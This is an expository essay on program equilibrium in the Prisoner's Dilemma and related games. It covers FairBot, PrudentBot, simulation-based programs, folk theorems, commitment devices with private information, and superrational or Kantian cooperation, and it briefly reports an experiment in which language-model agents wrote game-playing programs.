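Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If B switches to a program that cooperates with FairBot, B gets at most 3. If B switches to one that defects, FairBot also defects and B gets 1. Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

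### A proof without Löb's theorem

The proof shows that FairBots cooperate, but it is hard to imagine a player reasoning that way. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* changes the definition of fairness to give a simpler argument, developed from a suggestion by James Payor.

The new definition uses the idea of betrayal. A betrays B if A defects even though there is a proof that B cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the other player won't betray it.

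Suppose B is fair and there is a proof that A cooperates. A would have to defect to betray B, so the same proof rules out betrayal by A. B therefore cooperates. So a fair player never defects against someone who provably cooperates, which means it never betrays anyone.

If A is fair too, A can go through this argument about B. A then has a proof that B won't betray it, so A cooperates, and B cooperates for the same reason.

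In symbols, "A doesn't betray B" is □Y → X, so B's rule is Y ↔ □(□Y → X). If X has a proof, then □Y → X has one too, and B cooperates. This proves □X → Y, which means that B doesn't betray A. Since A cooperates when this has a proof, A cooperates. We never needed to assume that a statement is true if it has a proof.

We still need Löb's theorem to show that the old and new definitions of fairness are equivalent. But somebody who writes a program with the new definition from the start doesn't need that result.

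### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things about the other program:

- it cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- it defects against a program that always defects.

A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is impossible to exploit.

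PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for the second test. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails. The search could succeed only if Peano Arithmetic proved that a defector cooperates, which would make Peano Arithmetic inconsistent. Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (if it is consistent), so it can't rule this out. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

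Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs that decide purely by what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour, none can cooperate with FairBot and defect against a program that always cooperates without considering how its opponent treats a third program. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. Proofs about how the opponent acts towards it therefore can't distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates.

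Whether PrudentBot improves on FairBot depends on what we want from it. It earns more than FairBot, but it leaves an unconditional cooperator with 0, so its Kosoy coefficient towards that player is 0, while FairBot's is 1. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and make you much sicker, and with the right payoffs you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Hardly anybody would infect their friends to repay it. The example shows that we don't owe cooperation to everything that happens to benefit us, but not that we should exploit a person who trusts everyone. Barasz and colleagues also acknowledge that caring about the virus would change the payoffs.

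No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be the best program of its kind but didn't find one.

### Programs with a limited search

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch studies a version of FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs both cooperate if k is large enough, but both defect if k is too small for any useful proof.

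To show this, Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let □ₙ p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most n characters. Suppose the system proves, for every k,

□ₙ p(k) → p(k), where n = f(k).

Then, if f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. f has to grow because the proof must include the number k and the steps that check other proofs, which take up characters. In a proof system designed for easy checking, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is k, which grows much faster.

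The result also covers pairs of programs with different texts and limits, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. The limit has to increase with the length of the opponent's text, since longer programs take longer to reason about.

Critch considers two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Once A's program has proved that B's program will cooperate, B's program can't print "defect" and collect 5, even though nothing it prints can reach the other room in time to affect A's answer. A program that printed "defect" would be a different program, and no proof that it cooperates would exist.

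### DupocBot and CupodBot

Later work uses the name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", for the limited version of FairBot. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's text, we get CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects.

When two CupodBots with a large enough limit meet, both defect, even though CupodBot cooperates by default. Each finds a proof that the other will defect. The reasoning is the same as for two FairBots, which cooperate with each other even though they defect by default, but with the actions swapped.

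Critch, Dennis and Russell asked in 2022 what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answer this for their own proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). When the two programs have the same limit, whatever it is, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so in the running game DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

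The argument depends on a symmetry. The proof system has one symbol for each action, and its axioms treat the two symbols the same way. If we swap the symbols throughout a proof, we get another valid proof of the same length. So if we swap the actions in both programs, both outputs swap too.

Swapping cooperation and defection turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, so CupodBot can't exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Therefore, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

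Duclaux and colleagues note that the programs in this argument "make no reference to payoffs". The programs process "cooperate" and "defect" as just two symbols, whose names people chose with the payoffs in mind.

Arguments like this are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a computer program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but that doesn't affect the reliability of the proofs, because Lean checks them all. People still have to check that the definitions describe the intended programs.

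Some pairings remain unsolved. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that defects against CupodBot and cooperates with all others. This program looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, fails to find one and cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove that the search failed, but nobody knows whether that proof fits within its length limit. Duclaux and colleagues connect the question to an open problem about how long a proof a formal system needs to show that it contains no short contradictions. Depending on the answer, either both programs cooperate or DupocBot exploits the other.

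### Running the other program

Searching through every proof up to a useful length would take far too long in practice. Each program could instead run the other and copy its action, but then A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on without end.

Oesterheld's 2019 paper *Robust program equilibrium* gives a simple solution. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

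When two of these programs meet, each run simulates the other program with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates immediately, so the chain of simulations eventually ends with a run that cooperates. Each earlier run copies the action of the run it simulated, so both players cooperate. Each player's program leads to 1/ε runs on average, including its own, which is 3 runs if ε is 1/3 and 100 if ε is 1/100.

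Now suppose A submits this program and B submits one that always defects. A's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies B's defection. B's expected payoff is

5ε + 1 · (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

If ε is below 1/2, B expects less from defecting than the 3 it would get by cooperating. When B defects, A expects 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so a defector can exploit A's program a little, which it can't do to FairBot.

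It may seem that the programs are in equilibrium whenever ε is at most 1/2, but B can do better than always defecting. Suppose B's program cooperates with probability q. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The simulated run and the real one use separate random draws, so B will sometimes cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. B's expected payoff works out as

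1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

At q = 1 this equals 3. The slope there is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε. If the slope is negative, B gains by cooperating slightly less often. Because the curve bends downwards, a slope of zero or more at q = 1 means no smaller q is better. So always cooperating is a best response only if ε is at most 1/3.

For example, if ε is 0.4, B gets 2.6 by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating, but about 3.02 by cooperating five times out of six. If B starts from always cooperating and defects slightly more often, then per unit of probability it gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 3(1 − ε) because A's program copies the simulated defections. The loss is at least as large as the gain only if ε is 1/3 or less.

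This condition covers every program that B could submit, because any such program cooperates with A's program with some probability q, which is the same in a simulation as in the real game. A's program contains only the number ε, but anyone choosing a safe ε has to know something about B's payoffs.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more. If ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations can keep growing forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise the method to more players and to a wider range of equilibria. If the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can reach essentially the same outcomes as programs that compare texts, but otherwise they can reach only some of those outcomes.

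### The programs side by side

Here is what each program does and its payoff in the running example. The results for FairBot and PrudentBot assume an unlimited search, and the results for CupodBot assume a large enough search limit.

| Program | Cooperates when | Payoff against a program that always cooperates | Payoff against a program that always defects | Payoff against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
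| CliqueBot | the other text is identical | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | it can prove that the other cooperates | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | it can also prove that the other defects against a defector | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| CupodBot | it can't prove that the other defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | outright with probability ε, otherwise if the simulated opponent cooperates | 3 | 1 − ε | 3 |

None of these conditions contains a utility, so we could replace every number in the payoff table and the programs would still take the same actions against each other. They don't need a way to compare the players' utilities, or even either player's ranking of the outcomes. Payoffs matter only when we ask whether it would be wise to submit one of these programs.

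### What language models wrote

Until recently, researchers had to write such programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models could read and write them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models could read programs, using 239 that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They showed each of 12 models a program's code and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to find the right answers. To make sure the models weren't relying on helpful names and comments, they also tested versions with the comments removed and the names replaced by meaningless strings.

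The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly predicted 87.6% of the original programs and 84.2% of the most heavily disguised ones. Some weaker models did much better when the researchers asked them to reason step by step. Mistral Small went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original programs. Programs that act randomly were harder for all the models to predict.

The results suggest that models can work out what a program does without relying on its wording, which CliqueBot can't do. But a player who relies on a model that is wrong about one time in eight could end up cooperating with a program that defects. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but even a good prediction wouldn't give the guarantee that FairBot's proof does.

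In the second experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

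Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and others to use deception where it helped. Agents generally earned the most against those told not to exploit anybody. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't do much better than them.

The first set of programs made the most use of the opponent's code. Later programs relied much less on it and more on what the opponent had done in earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents themselves still paid attention to the code. A language model that judged the later programs classed only 9.9% of them as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

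The experiment is weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its setting suggests, because programs that play ten rounds can reward and punish each other without reading any code. FairBot and CliqueBot play only one round, so they must rely on the code they read. Tit-for-tat is also famous and probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

The second game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes one. Here the programs became more complex over time, as the agents tried to deal with the positions of the players and coins.

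Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Letting agents read each other's code therefore didn't guarantee that the cooperative ones would take over.

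One of the deceptive agents wrote a Coin Game program that lists its possible moves, predicts the opponent's reply to each and picks the move that leads to the best score. Unlike FairBot and CliqueBot, this program needs payoffs to choose a move, because nothing in its code labels moves as "cooperate" or "defect".

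## What must such programs still know about the other player's utility?

FairBot's code contains no payoffs, but it contains the word "cooperate". If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in the code, we get an unlimited version of CupodBot. Two copies of this program defect against each other, so each player gets 1 instead of 3 in the running game.

### The relabelling test

We can run this test on any program that mentions actions by name. FairBot and its swapped version have the same logic, which leads the two players to take matching actions. Only the label determines which action they match on. The logic doesn't reflect the fact that matching on "cooperate" gives each player a utility of 3 and matching on "defect" gives each player 1.

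In Oesterheld's program, the part that copies the simulated opponent doesn't name an action. Only the other part does, and if we change its "cooperate" to "defect", two copies of the program always defect, even if ε is only 1/100.

A player can catch some of these mistakes from its own payoffs. Two swapped FairBots are not a program equilibrium, because B could submit a program that always cooperates. A's program would find no proof that B defects, so it would cooperate too, and B would get 3 instead of 1. B needs only u_B to notice this. But two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing only its own program. Only someone who knows both players' payoffs can tell that a different pair of programs would be better for both.

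The label "cooperate" therefore conveys only that A and B each prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It doesn't require an exchange rate between their utilities.

### Games without a "cooperate" button

Suppose A sells flour and chooses one of ten delivery days, while B runs a bakery and chooses one of ten prices. Their actions have no names in common, and neither "day 4" nor "price 6" is cooperative in itself.

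We can still write a version of FairBot for this game. A's program delivers on day 4 if it can prove that B's program pays price 6, and B's program pays price 6 if it can prove that A's delivers on day 4. Löb's theorem applies as before, because it works for any statements about what the programs do. But it also works for the other 99 combinations of day and price, including those that would ruin both businesses. So somebody has to choose a target, the combination that the programs are written to reach.

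One natural rule is to choose a target that is a Pareto improvement on what would happen otherwise. This requires knowing how each player ranks the two outcomes, so it uses both utility functions. The rule also tends to leave many targets to choose from. If, for a given delivery day, the flour is worth 8 to B and costs A 3, every price between 3 and 8 leaves both players at least as well off as no sale.

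A bargaining solution is a rule that narrows the choice further. John Nash's solution, the best known, picks the outcome with the highest value of

(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the players' utilities if they fail to agree, and neither player may end up with less than that. In the running game, if failing to agree means mutual defection, mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4. No other permitted outcome scores higher, even if the players can randomise. Doubling B's payoffs doubles every score, so the choice stays the same, whereas it changed when we maximised the players' total utility. But both utility functions appear in the formula, and so does a prediction of what the players would do without an agreement.

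Once a programmer has done this calculation, the program needs only the answer. Its code might contain "day 4" and "price 6" but no utilities.

### The folk theorem for program equilibrium

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that programs can sustain a very wide range of targets. A pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of independent mixed strategies produces it and it gives each player at least its minmax value.

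To prove the theorem for two players, take a target (α\*, β\*) that gives A at least its minmax value v_A and B at least v_B. Let π_B be a strategy with which B holds A to v_A, and π_A a strategy with which A holds B to v_B. Both players submit the same text, which contains these instructions:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, play α\* for player A or β\* for player B.
2. Otherwise, play π_A for player A or π_B for player B.

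If both players submit this program, they reach the target. If A submits anything else, B's program plays π_B and A gets at most v_A, which is no more than the target gives it. The same argument applies to B, so the programs are in equilibrium.

No program equilibrium can give A less than v_A. In a two-player game, A has a mixed strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v_A whatever B does, and A could submit a program that always plays that strategy.

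The theorem covers mutual cooperation in the running game, but also outcomes that hardly anybody would call cooperative. Suppose the target is that A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability 1/3. A expects 1, its minmax value, and B expects 3 · 1/3 + 5 · 2/3, or about 4.33. A can't gain by submitting a different program, because B's program would then defect. A's Kosoy coefficient towards B is 1, while B's towards A is only 1/3. So we can't define cooperation as whatever happens in a program equilibrium, because the players also need a good target.

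### Punishing A requires knowing u_A

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof contain the punishments as fixed strategies, so their code doesn't mention utilities. But whoever writes π_B has to find the strategy β that minimises

max over α of u_A(α, β).

B's utility doesn't appear in this formula. To threaten A, B has to know what A dislikes. This requirement is easy to overlook in the Prisoner's Dilemma because "defect" is both B's selfish choice and the action that hurts A.

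In the following two games, B can't tell from its own payoffs which action would help A. A has a field below B's reservoir. A can help B repair the dam, which raises B's payoff by 3 and lowers A's by 1. B can open or shut the reservoir's gate, and B's payoff is the same either way. In the first game A grows rice, and the harvest is worth 4 to A with the gate open and 1 with it shut. In the second A grows wheat, and these values are reversed. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

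| | Rice, B opens | Rice, B shuts | Wheat, B opens | Wheat, B shuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **A doesn't help** | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |

A's minmax value is 1 in both games, but B has to shut the gate to hold A to that value if A grows rice, and open it if A grows wheat.

Suppose B thinks that A grows rice. B submits a program that opens the gate if A submits the same text, which makes A help, and shuts it otherwise. A rice farmer gets 3 by submitting this text and at most 1 by submitting anything else. But if A actually grows wheat, it gets 0 by submitting the text. If it submits a program that never helps, B shuts the gate as punishment, and A gets 4, its highest payoff in the game.

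A can also profit from misleading B. If A grows rice but convinces B that it grows wheat, B's program will threaten to open the gate unless A helps. A refuses, B opens the gate, and A gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by being honest. In the folk tale, Br'er Rabbit uses the same trick when he begs the fox not to throw him into the briar patch, where he grew up.

In some games, one punishment works whatever the other player's utility function is. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, call this a uniform punishment strategy. In one of their examples, two colleagues, A and B, each decide whether to represent their department at a meeting. If anybody goes, both get a benefit of 1. Someone who stays away also saves time, whose value θ only that person knows. If B stays away, A can get 1 by going or θ by not going. B can't hold A to less than the larger of these,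 so staying away is the harshest punishment for every value of θ. Forges and Salomon say that auctions and competition between a few firms often have such punishments. But B still has to know that A benefits when somebody attends.

The reservoir has no uniform punishment. If B doesn't know the crop, the most severe threat that works equally well against both kinds of farmer is to toss a coin. A farmer who refuses to help then expects 2.5, compared with 1 if B knows the crop.

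### Dividing ten dollars

Even when both players' utilities are known, there may be several good outcomes to choose from. Suppose each player's program reads the other's and outputs a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount its program output. Otherwise, neither gets anything. For now, each player's utility is the number of dollars it receives.

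A submits a program that asks for 5 against a copy of itself and plays a best response against any program that always asks for the same number. Two copies of A's program split the money evenly. But B can instead submit a program that always asks for 9. A's program reads that code and asks for 1, its best response. B then gets 9 instead of 5, so two copies of A's program are not a program equilibrium.

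A could instead submit a program that asks for 5 if the texts match and 10 if they don't. B would then get nothing by switching to "always 9", and the even split would be an equilibrium. But A would also get nothing against "always 9", when it could have had a dollar.

Whether A should give up that dollar depends on why B wrote a program that demands 9. If B wrote it expecting A to give in, B would have had no reason to do so once A's program was known to refuse. If B chose 9 without thinking about A, refusing costs A a dollar and deters nobody. B's code is the same in both cases, so A's program can't tell them apart by reading it.

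The threat to ask for 10 can support any split of the ten dollars, not just an even one. Each player's minmax value is 0, so every split is a program equilibrium outcome. If A's program is written for 5 each and B's for 6 to B and 4 to A, the texts differ, so both programs ask for 10 and both players get nothing, although either split would have been better for both.

The players can disagree like this even if both are trying to be fair. Suppose A's utility is still the number of dollars it gets, but each extra dollar is worth less to B, whose utility from y dollars is √y. B's programmer thinks an even split of the money is fair, so B's program asks for 5. A's programmer prefers Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises (10 − y) · √y. Among whole numbers, y = 3 gives the highest value, about 12.1, compared with 12 for y = 4 and 11.2 for y = 5, so A's program asks for 7. The two requests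 add up to 12, so neither player gets anything.

Agreeing to use Nash's solution wouldn't be enough if A were wrong about u_B. If A assumed that B valued money the way A does, A would ask for $5. B, knowing its own utility, would ask for $3, and $2 would go to waste.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) compares the problem of choosing among equilibria to a sale in a real estate office with many contracts. The sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They will probably manage this if they can talk first, but it is hard to imagine them managing it without talking.

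A less rigid program could tolerate some disagreement. Oesterheld told Filan that a player who cooperates in slightly the wrong way should still get a good outcome, but that it is unclear how severely to punish small deviations. In the division game, A's program could respond to a request for 6 by asking for 4 with probability 0.8 and for 5 otherwise. B would then expect 4.8 dollars from asking for 6, which is less than the 5 it could have had. A would expect 3.2 dollars instead of nothing.

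But the right probability depends on u_B. The response deters B from asking for 6 if B's utility is the number of dollars it gets. If B likes risk and its utility is the square of that number, B expects 0.8 · 36 = 28.8 from asking for 6 and gets 25 from asking for 5, so it will ask for 6.

### Commitments when everybody knows the payoffs

Tennenholtz's theorem and the main theorem of Kalai and colleagues both assume that the players know the whole payoff table. Kalai and colleagues study commitment devices, which are more general than programs. A device determines a player's action based on which device the other player has picked.

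If each shop's rule gives a price for every advertisement the other shop might publish, the rules always produce a definite result. This avoids contradictions like the one that arises when two shops each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Howard's metagames also avoid such contradictions, but they need a hierarchy of levels to do it.

Kalai and colleagues also let the players randomise together, which widens the range of outcomes they can reach. In one of their games, each player can fight or relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, both get 0. When the players randomise independently, their highest equal expected payoff is 3⅛ each, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they use a coin toss to decide who relinquishes, their expected payoff is 5 each.

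The players can toss the coin without a referee. Each secretly writes down 1 or 2 and submits it with a contract under which A fights if the numbers match and B fights if they differ. If either player chooses its number at random, both outcomes are equally likely, so the other can't rig the result. If one player refuses the contract, the other fights, which limits the refusing player's payoff to 2. To write this contract, the players must know that fighting is the right threat and that both prefer the coin toss to a fight.

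Commitment devices can also carry information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is in one of three places with equal probability. Two players live in different places among the three, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own. Both have to be present to dig it up, but they can't talk. Without devices, they can meet at the treasure at most two times out of three.

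Suppose each player can choose a stubborn device, which stays at home, or a flexible one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if both are flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet where the treasure is. But this works because both players want the other to find the treasure. A rice farmer who wants B to mistake it for a wheat farmer could choose a misleading device.

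### Commitments when utilities are private

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, studies players who have private information, called their types, when they commit. In the reservoir game, A's type is its crop, which determines u_A. Forges proves that the players' equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational.

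Payoffs are incentive compatible if no type of player would expect to gain by pretending to be another type. They are interim individually rational if the other players can choose a punishment, without knowing the player's type, such that no type would expect to gain by refusing the agreement and being punished.

The reservoir game shows how the conditions work. Suppose B doesn't know which crop A grows. B offers a contract under which A helps and names the crop, and B sets the gate to suit the crop named. If A refuses the contract, B tosses a coin to decide whether to open the gate. A gets 3 by signing and telling the truth, 0 by signing and naming the wrong crop, and 2.5 by refusing. A therefore signs and tells the truth, whichever crop A grows.

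B's threat is still weaker because B doesn't know the crop. If helping reduced A's payoff by 2 instead of 1, an honest farmer would get 2 from the contract and would prefer to refuse. If B knew the crop, it could still get A to help, because it could limit A's payoff to 1 if A refused.

Requiring incentive compatibility can rule out agreements that would benefit everybody. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation can't, in general, be sure of trading whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises them. Each has a reason to misstate what the goods are worth to them in order to get a better price.

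*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes this requirement by letting players prove their type. A player's device can also make this disclosure depend on the other player's device.

They illustrate why the condition matters with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 refuses it, they fight, which harms both. Country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 will refuse. Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, and country 1 could then attack it. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and if its army is strong, the countries go to war.

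With conditional disclosure, country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a suitable split and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such devices can reach any feasible payoffs that are interim individually rational. Each device discloses its owner's type and plays its part of the agreement only if the others have the right devices. Otherwise, it hides that type from the player who deviated and punishes them. The punishment doesn't require knowing the deviating player's type.

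They also write a program that does this without requiring the other program's text to match, by extending Oesterheld's method. The programs use shared random numbers and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which lets a deviator gain a little. The most that any player can gain is

ū · ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1/100, this is about 2% of ū.

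A player who can read the whole program may also read the private information stored in it. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure box that reports only their decisions and whatever they agree to disclose.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that the players know less than Tennenholtz's does, but still a lot. The players don't know each other's types at the start, but they share a list of the possible types, the probability of each combination of types and the payoffs it would produce. They also need a target for each combination. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that cooperation can still fail when several targets are efficient and arguably fair, as in the division game.

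In the reservoir game, B therefore doesn't need to know which crop A has planted, but B does need to know that it is either rice or wheat and how water affects each. If A has planted something else, A can't truthfully name either crop, and setting the gate by coin toss may not punish A.

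## Can a player find the cooperative choice from its own utility alone?

In the reservoir game, B can't help A without knowing how water affects A's crop, because the two players are in different positions. When both players are in the same position, each may be able to use its own utility as a guide to the other's.

### Reasoning from symmetry

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that perfectly rational players would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He imagined players who decide by reasoning alone and know this about each other. Because they face the same situation, valid reasoning leads them to the same action, so either both cooperate or both defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each cooperates.

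Hofstadter called players who reason like this "superrational". B needs only its own payoffs to compare 3 with 1. If we double B's payoffs, B compares 6 with 2 and reaches the same conclusion, so the argument needs no exchange rate between the players' utilities.

Superrational players could also randomise. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects

1 + 3p − p²,

which increases all the way to p = 1, so they still cooperate with certainty.

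*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) turns this calculation into a general rule for symmetric games. In a co-action equilibrium, each player chooses the probability that would give it the highest expected payoff if the other player used the same probability. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the exploited player gets 0, both players always cooperate if the temptation payoff is at most twice the reward for mutual cooperation. The running game meets this condition because its temptation payoff of 5 is less than twice its reward of 3.

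If we raise the temptation payoff to 10, each player does best by cooperating with probability 2/3. One player then exploits the other four times in nine, and each is equally likely to be the exploiter, so both expect about 3.67 instead of 3. Hofstadter's formula allows this kind of partial cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and he left readers to work out a version with a larger temptation. Sasidevan and Sinha later believed they were the first to allow it.

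The economist John Roemer uses the same comparison in a theory of moral behaviour. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2017), each player asks, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" He calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium, after Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. The player doesn't need to care about the other's welfare, because it asks only which shared strategy is best for itself.

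Roemer proves that this gives a Pareto-efficient result in any symmetric game where more activity by others always hurts you, such as fishing in a shared lake. Suppose another combination of catches were better for somebody and worse for nobody. If everyone else cut back to the level of the person who fishes least, that person would do at least as well as before. Everybody would then be fishing the same amount, and that person would prefer this amount to the Kantian one. This is impossible, because the Kantian amount is the shared amount that each person likes best. A similar proof covers games where others' activity always helps you.

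### Does your choice tell you what the other player will do?

Hofstadter tested his idea on twenty friends. Each chose one action to play against all nineteen others, for payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen people defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each.

One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, explained that his choice wouldn't affect what anybody else did, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed. Defecting then pays more whatever the others have chosen.

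Hofstadter replied that choices can match without influencing each other. Two children in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39. If one of them first writes 49 and then finds the mistake, the correction changes that child's belief about the answer in the other's sealed envelope, but not the answer itself. In the same way, a player persuaded by an argument to cooperate should expect that the others have already accepted the same argument.

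This reply deals with the charge that superrationality requires magic, but the comparison with arithmetic can also support defection. If the children would win a prize for both writing 49, that wouldn't make 49 the right answer. Similarly, a defender of standard game theory can say that defecting is the right answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that all rational players will find it independently, even though they would all be better off if they all cooperated.

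According to Sasidevan and Sinha, Ken Binmore objects that the argument considers only outcomes in which the players act alike, which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that players who randomise can reach every cell of the payoff table. But their players must still use the same probability as each other, so the objection applies to the choice of probability instead.

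Roemer accepts that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution to a truly one-shot game, but he thinks Kantian reasoning is natural where experience or custom gives people reason to trust each other. For example, some people may recycle only if they see enough of their neighbours doing so. On this view, Kantian equilibrium describes how some people cooperate, and a selfish player who reasons well might not follow it.

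Some evidence suggests that people treat a Prisoner's Dilemma differently from an ordinary choice. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) gave participants a choice with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma but no other person involved, and all of them chose the action that paid more. In an earlier experiment with equivalent payoffs and another player, 28% cooperated. The cooperators therefore probably weren't just confused about the payoffs, but they may have been generous rather than Kantian.

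### What counts as the same action?

A player can ask "what if we both did this?" only if it knows which of the other player's actions counts as "this". In the running game, the two players' actions share names, and the names match what the actions do. But if we keep A's payoffs and swap B's, A helps B by defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 5, 3 | 1, 5 |

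A prefers that both cooperate rather than both defect, since this gives it 3 instead of 1. B prefers that both defect, since this gives it 5 instead of 0. A therefore cooperates and B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 1. If A had defected and B had cooperated, A would have got 5 and B would have got 3.

We can fix the problem by renaming A's actions so that "cooperate" means the action that helps B. Both players then prefer matching on "cooperate", and they get 5 and 3. But A can't choose the right name from its own payoffs alone. As with reciprocity, it has to know something about u_B, even if only that B is in the same position.

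Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses a harder case that Roemer proposed. Two friends, A and B, each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. A prefers that they both hear Stravinsky, and B prefers that they both hear Bach.

| | B goes to Bach | B goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Bach** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Stravinsky** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

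If "the same action" means the same concert, the friends disagree about which one both should choose. If it means "go to your own favourite", they agree, because each gets 1 this way and 0 if both go to their less preferred concert. But they then spend the evening apart, though both would rather go together to either concert. Roemer relabels the actions in roughly this way and counts the result as a Kantian equilibrium, which Istrate finds unconvincing.

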